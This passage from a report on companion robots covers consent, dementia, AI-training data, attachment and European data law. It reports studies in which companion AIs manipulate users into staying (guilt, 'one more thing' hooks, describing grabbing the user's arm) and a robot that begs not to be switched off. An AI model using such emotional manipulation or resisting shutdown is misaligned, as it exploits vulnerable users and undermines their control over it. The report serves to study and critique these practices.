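A carer's agreement is hard to trust for the same reason. Suppose an older man's daughter has bought him a companion robot and also pays the carer who helps him wash. The carer may well say she doesn't mind the robot. A better arrangement would be to move it to another room or switch it off while she works, unless she asks for it to stay, so that she never has to object.

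### The Roomba photographs

The best-documented case of a home robot's pictures being used to train AI involves a robot vacuum, which isn't a social robot. The consent seemed sound on paper because the people who signed were adults who had volunteered to test a product, and many knew a lot about technology.

MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) followed an investigation the magazine had published the month before. One tester, Greg, was an engineer at a software company who had tried out about 50 products. When he unpacked a test version of iRobot's Roomba vacuum in December 2019, he knew it would collect data in his house to improve the company's AI.

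iRobot sent pictures from testers' and employees' homes to outside companies that label images for training. One of them, Scale AI, received more than two million, according to HotHardware. In one project in 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in the rooms, and some of the pictures showed people's faces. The workers shared at least 15 images in online groups where they discussed their work. One was of a child and another was of a woman on the toilet. Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* traces the same route, from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers to Scale AI, and on to a private Facebook group.

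iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer's data was involved. The company also ended its contract with Scale AI.

The main agreement that testers showed the magazine was about 1,300 words long and let iRobot use video and images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". The agreements did not explicitly mention that people would view and label personal images. iRobot said that tests which collected images for labelling had their own specific terms. It also encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, "including children", out of the rooms where the robot worked. Testers ran the vacuum several times a week for weeks, so a family following this advice would have had to keep its children out of those rooms each time.

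Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would tag videos from his home and thought the company had disclosed this responsibly. He still objected that a contractor had been able to export the images. Better wording might have helped Greg, who was surprised by how much human review there was, but it couldn't have helped Igor, who was objecting to a security failure.

Albert Fox Cahn, who heads the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, also objected that one person had to vouch for the consent of everyone in the home, even though the robot put all of them at risk. The testers got gift cards worth $30 to $120. One received $30 for three months of daily data, and anyone who lived with him presumably got nothing.

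### When the owner has dementia

Many people buy companion robots for an older relative, and some of those relatives have dementia. In law and medicine, "capacity" means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person can therefore have the capacity to choose lunch but not to sell a house, and the capacity of someone with dementia can change between morning and evening. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity.

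Suppose Edith, who is 84 and has mild dementia, moves into a care home in January. A nurse shows her a talking robot and explains that the robot sends what she says to a company, which keeps it and uses it to improve its AI. Edith repeats this in her own words and agrees. By June she has forgotten the conversation. She greets the robot happily every morning, but when the nurse asks where her words go, she says they stay in the room.

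Edith's agreement in January was genuine, but it is unclear how long it should last. Under ordinary terms of service, one click can cover years of conversation, including conversations the person no longer knows are being recorded. Her care home could handle this in three ways, and probably needs all of them.

Supported decision-making gives Edith help while leaving the decision to her. The nurse might ask her in the morning, when she is at her best, one question at a time, using a picture of the robot and a faraway building. "Do you like talking to it?" is much easier to answer than "May the company train a model on this?", and she might be able to answer the first question long after she can no longer answer the second.

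With proxy consent, someone with legal authority, such as a daughter with power of attorney, decides for Edith. The daughter should choose what Edith would have wanted, so it matters whether Edith used to shred her bank statements or read her letters aloud to the neighbours. But relatives may have interests of their own. One man Bell and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of a robot as "a really good watchdog" that would alert him if anything happened to his mother. His motive is kind, but it makes him a poor judge of how much his mother should be watched.

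Assent is a person's willingness to go along with something when she can't give full legal consent. Care staff can check it repeatedly by watching whether Edith smiles at the robot, ignores it, pushes it away or puts a towel over it. In research on people who lack capacity, English law requires researchers to withdraw anyone who seems to object.

Assent works well for the robot's companionship, because Edith can see and hear the robot and push it away. It doesn't work for training, which happens on a distant server, and her smile at breakfast doesn't show what she thinks of that training. The sensible default for June is that the robot keeps talking to her while the company stops using new conversations for training. The company should also delete the recordings once it no longer needs them to look after her.

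The same English law limits the research that a proxy's agreement can permit. A study of people who lack capacity must either offer them some benefit in proportion to the burden, or pose negligible risk and add to knowledge about their condition or the care of people who have it. Training a speech recogniser to understand people with dementia might pass that test, but training a general model to write better emails would not. These rules protect people in research studies, and may never apply to a company that is only improving its product.

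### ElliQ in New York and Hyodol in South Korea

Governments and welfare services already give companion robots to isolated older people. New York State announced in May 2022 that it would give away more than 800 ElliQ tabletop robots, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). Later reports gave different numbers. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), an industry notice from August, described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but a month later Fortune (2023) put the number of recipients at just over 300. By March 2026 the state had placed about 750 of some 900 robots, according to Hoodline (2026).

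*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of consent. Several of its authors, including Dor Skuler, work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics. Across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, the company collected all usage and interaction data for "research and product improvements". The privacy policy and terms of service included consent to collect the data and share it with partners. The paper doesn't specify whether the older person, a relative or a caseworker accepted those terms.

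Hoodline reports that active users in New York spend about 23 minutes a day with ElliQ, or 140 hours a year. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that ElliQ's proprietary software makes it unclear how the robot learns from its users, so a caseworker would struggle to explain to someone accepting the robot what it does with those hours.

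Someone on a low income who dislikes the terms of a free robot also can't easily pay for one instead. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that ElliQ costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee without a public programme, which comes to $970 in the first year.

Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll that talks like a loving grandchild, reminds people to take their medicine and asks how they slept. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 people who had one at home in rural or medically underserved areas. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. Everyone gave written consent to the use of their survey answers as part of their consent to a remote mental health service. Half had no formal education, so someone probably read the form aloud to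 many of them. The doll passes everything it monitors to guardians and local welfare centres.

| | ElliQ in New York | Hyodol in rural South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| How people consented | Privacy policy and terms of service | Written consent within a remote mental health service |
| Who can receive the data | Intuition Robotics, research partners, and a clinician if the user shares a weekly report | Guardians, welfare centres and researchers |
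| People measured | 107 | 278 |
| Reported benefit | "95% reduction in loneliness" | Loneliness down from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale of 20 to 80; people at high risk of depression down from 92 to 51 |
| Comparison group | None | None |

New York's 95% doesn't show that loneliness fell by 95%. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) explains the figure by describing how often people used the robot. The 95% may be a share of people, as in Broadbent and colleagues' earlier survey of 173 users, where 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. ElliQ itself asked the survey questions, which might make polite people less frank. The people who replied had also used the robot on more days than those who didn't.

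The Hyodol results are more modest and easier to believe, but they are also uncertain. Jung and colleagues surveyed people first between December and March and again between July and November, so better weather may explain some of the improvement. The home care participants were also receiving may explain some of it too. Among the 14 participants with clinically diagnosed depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly.

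More people can hear a conversation with a Hyodol robot than its owner might expect. In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) studied 12 frequent users, four of them older adults, over eight months. The system first stored all 13,403 pieces of dialogue as audio. One researcher listened to the recordings to correct the transcripts, and a second checked a sample. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help group statements from the transcripts into themes. The users had given informed consent, and at the end the researchers asked them to comment on the interpretations, which is much more than a company normally does for its customers.

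Lee and colleagues included only people whose case managers judged them cognitively able to hold a conversation. That judgement could go out of date over eight months, and the oldest participant was 91. People with cognitive impairment are also given such robots. *Effects of Companion Robots on Depression and Social Isolation* (Lee, 2023) cites preliminary South Korean studies with low-income patients who lived alone and had cognitive impairment, and reports that their sleep and cognition improved.

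The question of consent comes up again when a robot's owner dies. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot and the secrets it holds after its owner's death. Intuition Robotics needs an answer fairly soon, because it keeps personal information for at least six years.

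### What a refusal would cost

A care home could avoid all these difficulties by keeping robots away from anyone who can't fully consent, but for some people that would be a real loss. Elicati, a New Yorker who had lost her husband of 65 years, told Fortune that ElliQ gave her somebody to talk to. When she fell in her TV room and called out, the robot rang a neighbour and then her daughter. In The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), she calls it "the closest thing to a human that I could have in my home".

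Unlike Elicati, Edith can no longer fully speak for herself, but she can still enjoy a conversation. Taking the robot away to protect her autonomy would overrule the one preference she still expresses clearly. Taking such robots away would also hurt the loneliest people most. A woman whose children visit every day can do without a talking robot, but 80% of the Hyodol users were widowed.

This is a strong argument for letting Edith have the robot but a weak one for letting the company train on what she says, because she gets her conversation either way. Even the phone call after a fall only requires the robot to listen and react, and the company doesn't have to keep the recording for six years. Intuition Robotics could reply that it built a better companion by studying how people used it. But it did this in 2018 and 2019 with about 200 testers, some of whom also agreed to an external camera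 that recorded their interactions, so a company can improve a robot for older people by asking a limited group to take part.

Some people won't want the robot. Users have found it invasive or patronising when companion robots start conversations, according to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots*. Some of the older Korean Americans in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* returned their Hyodol robots. Care homes and welfare services should make returns easy, accept them without asking for a reason, and ensure the data is deleted.

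### A study that would settle it

Trials in medical research have found that longer conversations and better consent forms can help people understand what they are agreeing to. Nobody seems to have tested this with home robots. Researchers have mostly asked people what they would like. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, went further and involved nine young adults in designing a talking robot, including its terms of service, on the grounds that such terms often fail to produce meaningful consent. But a laboratory study with nine people can't show whether the resulting terms would work in a home. Li and colleagues plan a longer study in people's homes.

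A randomised trial could answer the question. Researchers would give the same companion robot to a few hundred households. Half would accept ordinary terms of service during set-up, and the other half would get a separate opt-in for AI training. The app would offer this opt-in after a month, once it had shown those households some of their own transcripts, and would ask again every three months.

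Six months later, the researchers would ask everyone the same factual questions: whether the company keeps what they say, whether its staff or contractors can read it, and whether deleting it removes its effect on a model already trained on it. They would then explain the correct answers and ask whether people wanted to change their choice. The share who did would be the best measure of how uninformed the original consent was.

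If 40% of the first group could answer correctly, the trial would need about 97 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. To allow for a third dropping out, the researchers would need to recruit about 146 per group. They would need separate groups of people with mild dementia, with a clinician checking their capacity at each round. They would have to interview partners, regular visitors and paid carers confidentially. They would also need a robot maker willing to disclose exactly what it does with the recordings, because otherwise nobody could mark the answers.

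If understanding rose sharply, regulators would have good reason to require the better design. If most people still got the questions wrong after seeing their own transcripts and being asked three times, redesigning the "I agree" button probably wouldn't help, and the limits on training would have to come from rules that apply whatever the owner clicked.

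## Whether attachment to a robot draws out more data

A better opt-in lets people decide what happens to their words after they have spoken, but it does not change how the robot affects what they say. Miko sells its talking robot with the slogan "Built to be your new best friend", as Veltman reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and most children tell a best friend things they would not tell an appliance. If affection makes people reveal more, the robot's big eyes and kind voice are part of how the company collects data, even if nobody designed them for that.

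Attachment to a robot could draw out more data by making people confide more, talk longer or do what the robot asks more readily. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, but rarely with robots in people's homes.

### Whether people confide more over time

In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) followed 39 adults in Britain who talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, twice a week for five weeks. In each session, Pepper asked three questions about everyday subjects such as work, money and friends, and replied with stock phrases like "I see" or "I am sorry to hear that". People's answers grew by about five words per session, so a typical answer in the tenth session was roughly twice as long as in the first. Over the whole study, people said about 50% more than they would have if their answers had stayed the same length.

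This is good evidence that people open up to a robot with time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attachment. Everyone talked to the same friendly robot, so practice at answering its questions could explain the growth. They also talked to it over Zoom, while an experimenter chose its lines. Typical differences between participants were about as large as the change over five weeks, so a company that wanted more speech data might gain more by finding talkative customers than by making quiet ones more attached to their robots.

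*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with unpaid carers of relatives or friends, whose answers also grew longer. *The impact of encouraging utterances* describes a similar pattern in a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion app with no body.

*Getting acquainted* reports that the bond between a child and a robot was related to how intimate the child's disclosures were, but not to how much the child disclosed. Word counts may therefore miss what matters most, since one sentence about crying at school may reveal more than ten minutes of talk about dinosaurs.

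An agent's memory may be one reason people open up to it. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to an on-screen voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent could bring up things they had told it before. When students felt that it remembered and understood them, they tended to feel more comfortable talking about personal matters in the next session. A pleasant, natural conversation did not have this lasting effect. However, the study had no comparison agent without memory, and students who already felt close to the agent were more likely to think it remembered them. The students also rated their own comfort, which is not the same as telling the agent more.

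Some designers try to draw people out by having the robot talk about itself. *Eliciting a User’s Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* applies the idea to older people at home, so that a robot can learn what they like. It doesn't always work. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot that shared more about itself during a joint task spoke 745 words on average, against 610 for a more reserved version, but the roughly 50 participants said no more to one than to the other.

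A robot's body may not add much to what people disclose, at least at first. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) concludes that the listener's physical form did not shape what people talked about in a single session with a human, a robot or a bodiless agent. Laban and colleagues had earlier found that people told a human more than they told a robot.

Young children may distinguish less between robots and people. In one experiment, an investigator told each child, aged four to six, a secret to keep. During a game of follow-the-leader, an adult and a humanoid robot each prompted the child to tell it. The children were about as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed similar amounts of prompting. The researchers hoped that robots might one day help to interview children who had been mistreated. A toy maker could use the same method to get private information from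 children, and would not need them to become attached first, because the children in the experiment had only just met the robot.

### Whether a robot can keep people talking

The clearest experiments on keeping users in a conversation longer used apps rather than robots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. An AI played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Flourish, a wellness app, never tried to stop the user from leaving. The other five tried to in 37% of goodbyes overall, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

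In one experiment, researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Words they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wished them a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 2.5 |
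| Begged them not to go, because it existed only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Complained that they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Described grabbing them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Said it had "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 17.4 |

This is a weak way to collect words. The most effective reply produced about 15 more words than a polite goodbye. An owner who talks to a robot for 20 minutes a day, the rate assumed earlier, says about 2,600 words, so one such reply a day would add about 0.6%. It would matter more for a robot with a camera, because 82 extra seconds is about 7% more video.

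The companions' messages also didn't keep people talking through affection. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger explained some of people's responses to the pushier messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too".

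In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after a five-minute chat and a 15-minute one. But ten extra minutes is little time to build a relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better on people who have used a companion for much longer.

In a final experiment, people who read these exchanges were more inclined to stop using an app that begged or grabbed the user. They were no more inclined to stop using one that offered "one more thing", which was the most effective tactic, so companies have the least reason to drop it.

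Some AI toys already do something similar. According to Hughes, PIRG reported in November 2026 that certain chatbot toys acted upset when a child had to leave. Such tests don't measure how long a child stays. Children may find it harder than adults to walk away, but De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults.

Interest in a robot usually fades over weeks. *The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week trial in an elementary school in which children chose to play with a humanoid robot less and less often. In another trial, toddlers lost interest over about two months, even though the robot danced to entertain them.

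Designing a robot to build a relationship with its user might slow this decline. *Perceived human-robot relational structures* describes a month-long study in which people talked daily to an on-screen character. People whose character showed empathy and remembered personal details trusted it more, and were more eager to continue, than people whose character kept to the task. Wanting to continue is weaker evidence than actually continuing. ElliQ's figure of 23 minutes a day in New York covers only active users, so it doesn't show how many people lost interest.

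### Whether people do what a robot asks

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a psychology experiment from the 1950s. Participants in the original said which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. The adaptation used three small humanoid robots to give the wrong answers. Children aged 7 to 9 did worse on these questions than children who did the task alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Random errors would have matched about half the time, since each question had only two wrong lines.

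Adults went along with other people but not with the robots. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* also finds that, in the wider research, adults have often resisted robots, while children under ten tend to go along with them.

The experiment had only 22 children in the robot group. Vollmer and colleagues had no group of children facing other children, so they could not compare the robots' influence with that of classmates. The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought in the robots. They had also only just met the robots, so their mistakes are evidence of peer pressure, not attachment.

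Questionnaires can exaggerate this kind of influence. In *Who will you imitate?*, schoolchildren reported copying a robot's odd movements more than the video showed they had. The researchers suspected the children gave the answer they thought was right.

Adults are easier to sway when a robot pleads for itself. In a German experiment published in 2018, 85 people could switch off a small humanoid robot they had just been talking to. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was scared. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot didn't beg. People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike before it begged, so fondness for a friendly robot doesn't explain the hesitation well. The researchers suggested that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

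A robot's manner and body can both affect how people respond to it. *Eliciting a User's Preferences* describes a study in which a submissive robot was better than a directive one at getting people to keep up healthy habits. Andriella and colleagues cite health care research in which people followed instructions more readily from a physical robot than from a tablet.

None of these experiments tested whether people would share data if a robot asked them to. A toy could ask a child to open its camera shutter, or to get a parent to turn on its memory. Some children who accept a robot's judgment about a line they can see for themselves would probably agree. An adult who resists a robot's judgment about a line might still find it hard to refuse a familiar companion robot that asks to keep their conversations.

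### How attachment and data could feed each other

Critics worry that these effects could reinforce one another. Suppose a widower grows fond of his robot and tells it about his wife's last months. The company trains its next model on thousands of conversations like his, including people's pauses, facial expressions and tones of voice. The new model is better at consoling people, so he grows fonder of the robot and tells it more.

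| Step | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel close to a robot tell it more | Answers to Pepper grew over ten sessions | A comparison with a less likeable robot |
| The company keeps emotional data | Moxie's and ElliQ's policies, and the exposed Eiliko profiles | Little; some companies do this |
| The data makes a model better at handling emotion | Experiments in which chatbots learned from users' reactions | A companion-robot maker known to have done this with customers' recordings |
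| A more skilful robot deepens attachment | Robots and characters that designers made more supportive built stronger bonds | A robot that became more skilful by training on its own users |

Evidence for the last step includes *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being*, an eight-week study of 70 people. A robot that behaved like a supportive peer built a better working relationship with participants than one that gave the same exercises as a coach or one that acted only as an assistant. But designers gave the peer robot its manner, so the study doesn't show that training on recordings of users would have produced it.

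The step from recordings to emotional skill is the most speculative, although researchers are working on parts of it. *A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots* (2025) concerns software that recognises when people disclose something to a robot. A company could use such software to make a robot respond more kindly, or to find the most revealing evenings in a year of recordings.

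A smaller loop needs no training. The robot stores notes about one person and mentions them later, so the person feels remembered and becomes more comfortable telling it personal things. Sumida and colleagues' results fit this loop fairly well. The loop can run entirely inside one home if the notes stay there.

The larger loop would probably slow over time. In Ma and colleagues' robot experiments, each doubling of the data brought roughly the same improvement. If emotional skill follows a similar curve, each further gain of the same size would need twice as much conversation as the last, and the widower has limited time to talk. A company could collect more conversation by selling more robots, so sales growth would probably drive the loop more than any one owner's affection.

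A company could also start the loop by accident if it trained a model to keep people talking. Such training could favor the "one more thing" reply, which drew about 16 times as many messages as a polite goodbye. Similarly, Andriella and colleagues argue that a company that tests its robot by measuring engagement will count successful manipulation as good performance.

### Telling manipulation from warmth

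Ordinary kindness influences people too. A nurse who sits down and asks gently will usually learn more than one who stands in the doorway with a form, and few would call the first nurse manipulative. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them mainly towards the goals of the system or its designer, at the expense of what they would want on reflection. Influence can be acceptable if it is open, serves the person's own goals, and leaves them informed and free to refuse.

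By this test, a robot may ask its owner how a hospital appointment went if he wants the company, knows that it remembers and can easily change the subject. It may say "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" to tell him that his daughter rang, but saying this when it has nothing to tell him is manipulative. A toy that acts upset when a child wants to go to dinner fails because it makes leaving harder. Eiliko's "Your secrets are safe with me" fails on openness because the company's servers held the whole conversation.

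In October, New York banned chatbot features that foster emotional dependency in children. A child can come to depend on a robot that never misleads anyone, so a robot could pass Andriella and colleagues' test and still cause the harm this law is meant to prevent.

The test is hardest to apply to questions that are also useful for collecting data. Suppose two robots ask their owners, "Are you feeling lonely tonight?" One company uses the answer to suggest ringing a friend. The other added the question because its engineers need more recordings of lonely people. Only the second company is being manipulative, but a tester can't tell which one it is by talking to the robots.

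One way to test a robot's question is to consider whether the company would still want the robot to ask it if the company had to delete the answer that night. A company that wants to comfort its customers should still want the question asked. The test won't catch every bad motive, because a company may also use a question to keep people subscribing, but it separates questions that help during the conversation from those that mainly produce a useful recording.

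Owners are badly placed to apply these tests themselves. Andriella and colleagues argue that people are least critical of robots in trusted roles, such as therapist, tutor or carer, and that robots also have the most influence in these roles.

### Comfort and memory without a company archive

Robot makers can reply that attachment does people good. In Laban and colleagues' first study, people were in a better mood after talking to Pepper and reported less loneliness over the weeks. The carers in the second study became less stressed, more accepting of their role and less inclined to blame others. *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* (2025) reports that loneliness and stress fell over five sessions with a robot that used a language model. Lonelier and more stressed participants talked more about missing or longing for close relationships, so the people with the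 most to gain may also be telling the robot the most sensitive things.

The benefits may be smaller than they look. Laban and colleagues had no control group in the first study, so some people might have felt better over those five weeks anyway. *The impact of encouraging utterances* cites a two-week experiment with 296 first-year university students in which talking to a chatbot did less to reduce loneliness than talking to another student.

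The therapeutic argument still has some merit. Many people have nobody to talk to in the evening, and some carers hide their worries from the person they look after. Laban and colleagues think putting feelings into words may itself help.

But, as with Edith in her care home, a company can provide the comfort without keeping the recordings. Pepper called people by name and otherwise followed a script, so it could not use what they had confided in one session during a later one, and they still felt better. The researchers kept recordings to analyse, but Pepper's replies did not depend on them.

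Personalisation gives companies a stronger reason to keep personal data, because a robot can't adapt to someone without information about them. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from a personalised on-screen or voice-only tutor. They also describe the "privacy–personalisation paradox", in which people say they worry about their privacy but still disclose personal information to get a service that suits them. This could mean that customers accept the exchange, as companies may conclude, or equally that they have no other way to get the service.

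Memory can also make a robot less pleasant to talk to. Leite and Lehman (2016), in *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, studied what happens when a robot tries to personalise a conversation by mentioning something the child didn't know it had sensed. A child might find "You look tired today" caring, or might wonder how long the robot has been watching. A robot that still asks about a friend who moved away two years ago is also less considerate than one that has stopped asking. Andriella and colleagues treat selective forgetting as a useful function because it keeps the robot's information about a person up to date and reduces the amount of private information stored.

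A robot can store its notes about a family on the device and do some of its recognition there too. Miko told Veltman that face recognition on the Miko 3 is optional, is meant to make the robot more personal and runs entirely on the device. If that is accurate, the robot can greet a child by name without the company receiving a picture.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compared a robot designed for attachment with a plainer one in people's homes and measured how much data each collected. Researchers could do this by giving each household one of four versions of a robot, all with the same sensors, voice and language model. Two versions would be warm, offering sympathy and saying they had enjoyed a conversation, and two would be polite and businesslike. One warm version and one businesslike version would remember earlier conversations, and the others would start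 afresh each day. The researchers would assign the versions at random and tell everyone that several existed.

The trial should last at least six months, because the novelty of a robot can take about two months to wear off. Households that put the robot away should stay in the analysis, with zero words recorded for them from then on. Otherwise the results would cover only people who liked their robot enough to keep using it.

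The researchers would count words and minutes each day. Raters who did not know which version a household had would judge how intimate the conversations were in a sample. At the end, the robot would ask half the households in each group to share their recordings for AI training, and the other half would get the same request by letter. If more people agreed when the robot asked, the difference would show how much its influence was worth to the company.

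If people differ in talkativeness as much as Laban and colleagues' participants did, a trial would need about 264 households for an 80% chance of detecting that a warm robot draws out 25% more words, and more if some households dropped out. With 70 people in three groups, the eight-week companion study could reliably detect only a difference of about 60% or more. A company with thousands of robots in use could run most of the larger trial through a software update, but it would not have to publish the results.

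If the warm robots gathered no more words, intimate conversations or permissions, critics should stop describing friendliness as a way of collecting data, though they could still object to what companies do with the recordings. If the robots gathered more only when they had memory, keeping that memory in the home would remove much of the problem. But if warmth alone led them to gather more, a rule that limits data collection to what the robot needs would have to cover its personality as well as its sensors.

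## Whether existing law covers training on robot data

Many countries already limit what companies may do with recordings of people, but legislators wrote those laws mostly with websites, phones and hospitals in mind. Suppose Marta is chatting with her companion robot when her neighbour Paul drops in and tells her that he has started taking antidepressants. The robot records them both, its software classifies Paul's mood as low, and the robot's maker stores the transcript. A year later the maker trains a general model on that transcript and a few million others.

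Marta accepted the maker's terms when she set up the robot, but Paul never did and may not have noticed that it was listening. Nobody has shown that a companion-robot maker has trained general AI on data from its robots, so any answer about whether existing law covers this has to come from the wording of the laws and from cases about other products.

### Paul's rights in Europe

If Marta and Paul live in Lyon, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so it would cover the transcript if the transcript included Paul's name or mentioned that he lives next door to Marta. Marta is probably exempt because the regulation excludes purely household activities, but the company behind the robot owes Paul the same duties it owes her.

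The company needs one of six legal grounds to use the recording. Three of them cover legal duties, emergencies and public tasks, none of which apply to training a commercial model. Paul has not consented and has no contract with the company. That leaves "legitimate interests", which a company can rely on without asking anyone if it has a lawful interest, it needs the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people recorded do not outweigh that interest.

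The maker would easily satisfy the first condition, because building a better model is an ordinary business aim. Necessity would be harder to show. If a few hundred paid volunteers could supply the same kind of conversation, the maker does not need Paul's. The weighing of rights would probably go against the maker too, because regulators ask what people could reasonably expect, and few people expect a chat over coffee to train an AI system. A company that wanted video of Marta's dishwasher would have a much better case.

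In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so and had given people a way to object. But Paul's remark was not public, and nobody gave him a way to object.

Sensitive data, such as a mention of antidepressants, creates a separate obstacle. The GDPR prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, politics or sex life unless an exception applies, and the realistic exception here is explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole batch if it contains even one sensitive item. Years of conversation with a companion robot will nearly always contain one.

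The regulation also has a purpose limitation rule, which lets a company reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Regulators consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. These criteria resemble Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. Training a model to write emails for strangers is very different from keeping Marta company. If the company relied on her consent to collect the data, it would normally have to ask her again.

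The GDPR's data minimisation rule may help less. Pusztahelyi and Stefán (2022), in *Household Social Robots*, argue that it only slightly limits a companion robot, which needs a very large amount of data to converse, adapt and develop, much of it biometric data about the user and anyone else present. This is a fair point about a robot that has to understand what Marta just said, but it is much weaker for a general model, which developers can build without data from her kitchen.

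The closest official guidance concerns voice assistants such as Alexa. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, distinguished registered users from "accidental" users, who are recorded by a device they did not mean to use. The board treated training and answering a request as separate purposes, and thought that a company could not usually rely on its service contract to justify training.

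### The 2024 opinion on AI models

In December 2024, in response to questions from Ireland's regulator, the same board said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, through attacks or ordinary questions, is insignificant. If someone could extract Paul's remark from the model, the GDPR would apply to the model as well as to the transcript.

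The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the company meets all the conditions. Safeguards, such as letting people opt out before training starts and without giving a reason, help the company's case.

It also considered models that a company has trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the company, make it delete some or all of the data, or make it delete the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, so the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. A maker could therefore pay a fine for training on Paul's words and keep selling the model.

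The two rules that protect Paul best cover sensitive data and the compatibility of purposes. The board left both out of the opinion, so European regulators have yet to agree how they apply to a case like his.

Paul could complain to the French regulator, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. He could also sue for compensation. Either way, he first has to find out what the company did. It should have told him when it recorded him, but the only obvious way for a robot to do that is to interrupt the conversation. If the company files its transcripts under codes it cannot trace back to a person, as Embodied did with Moxie's, it may be able to refuse him access or deletion until he provides details that show which words are his.

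One case suggests that regulators will act against companion products once they examine them. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("Regulatory themes and compliance limits for human-like AI interaction") by Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The authority also opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

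### The attempt to make AI training easier

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and several other data and cyber laws (summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). A proposed new GDPR article, 88c, would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI.

The law firm Noerr supported the article. Its *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* calls the present reliance on consent barely workable and argues that the change, backed by a right to object, would reduce legal uncertainty. The European data protection bodies had also supported it, as long as the law included safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

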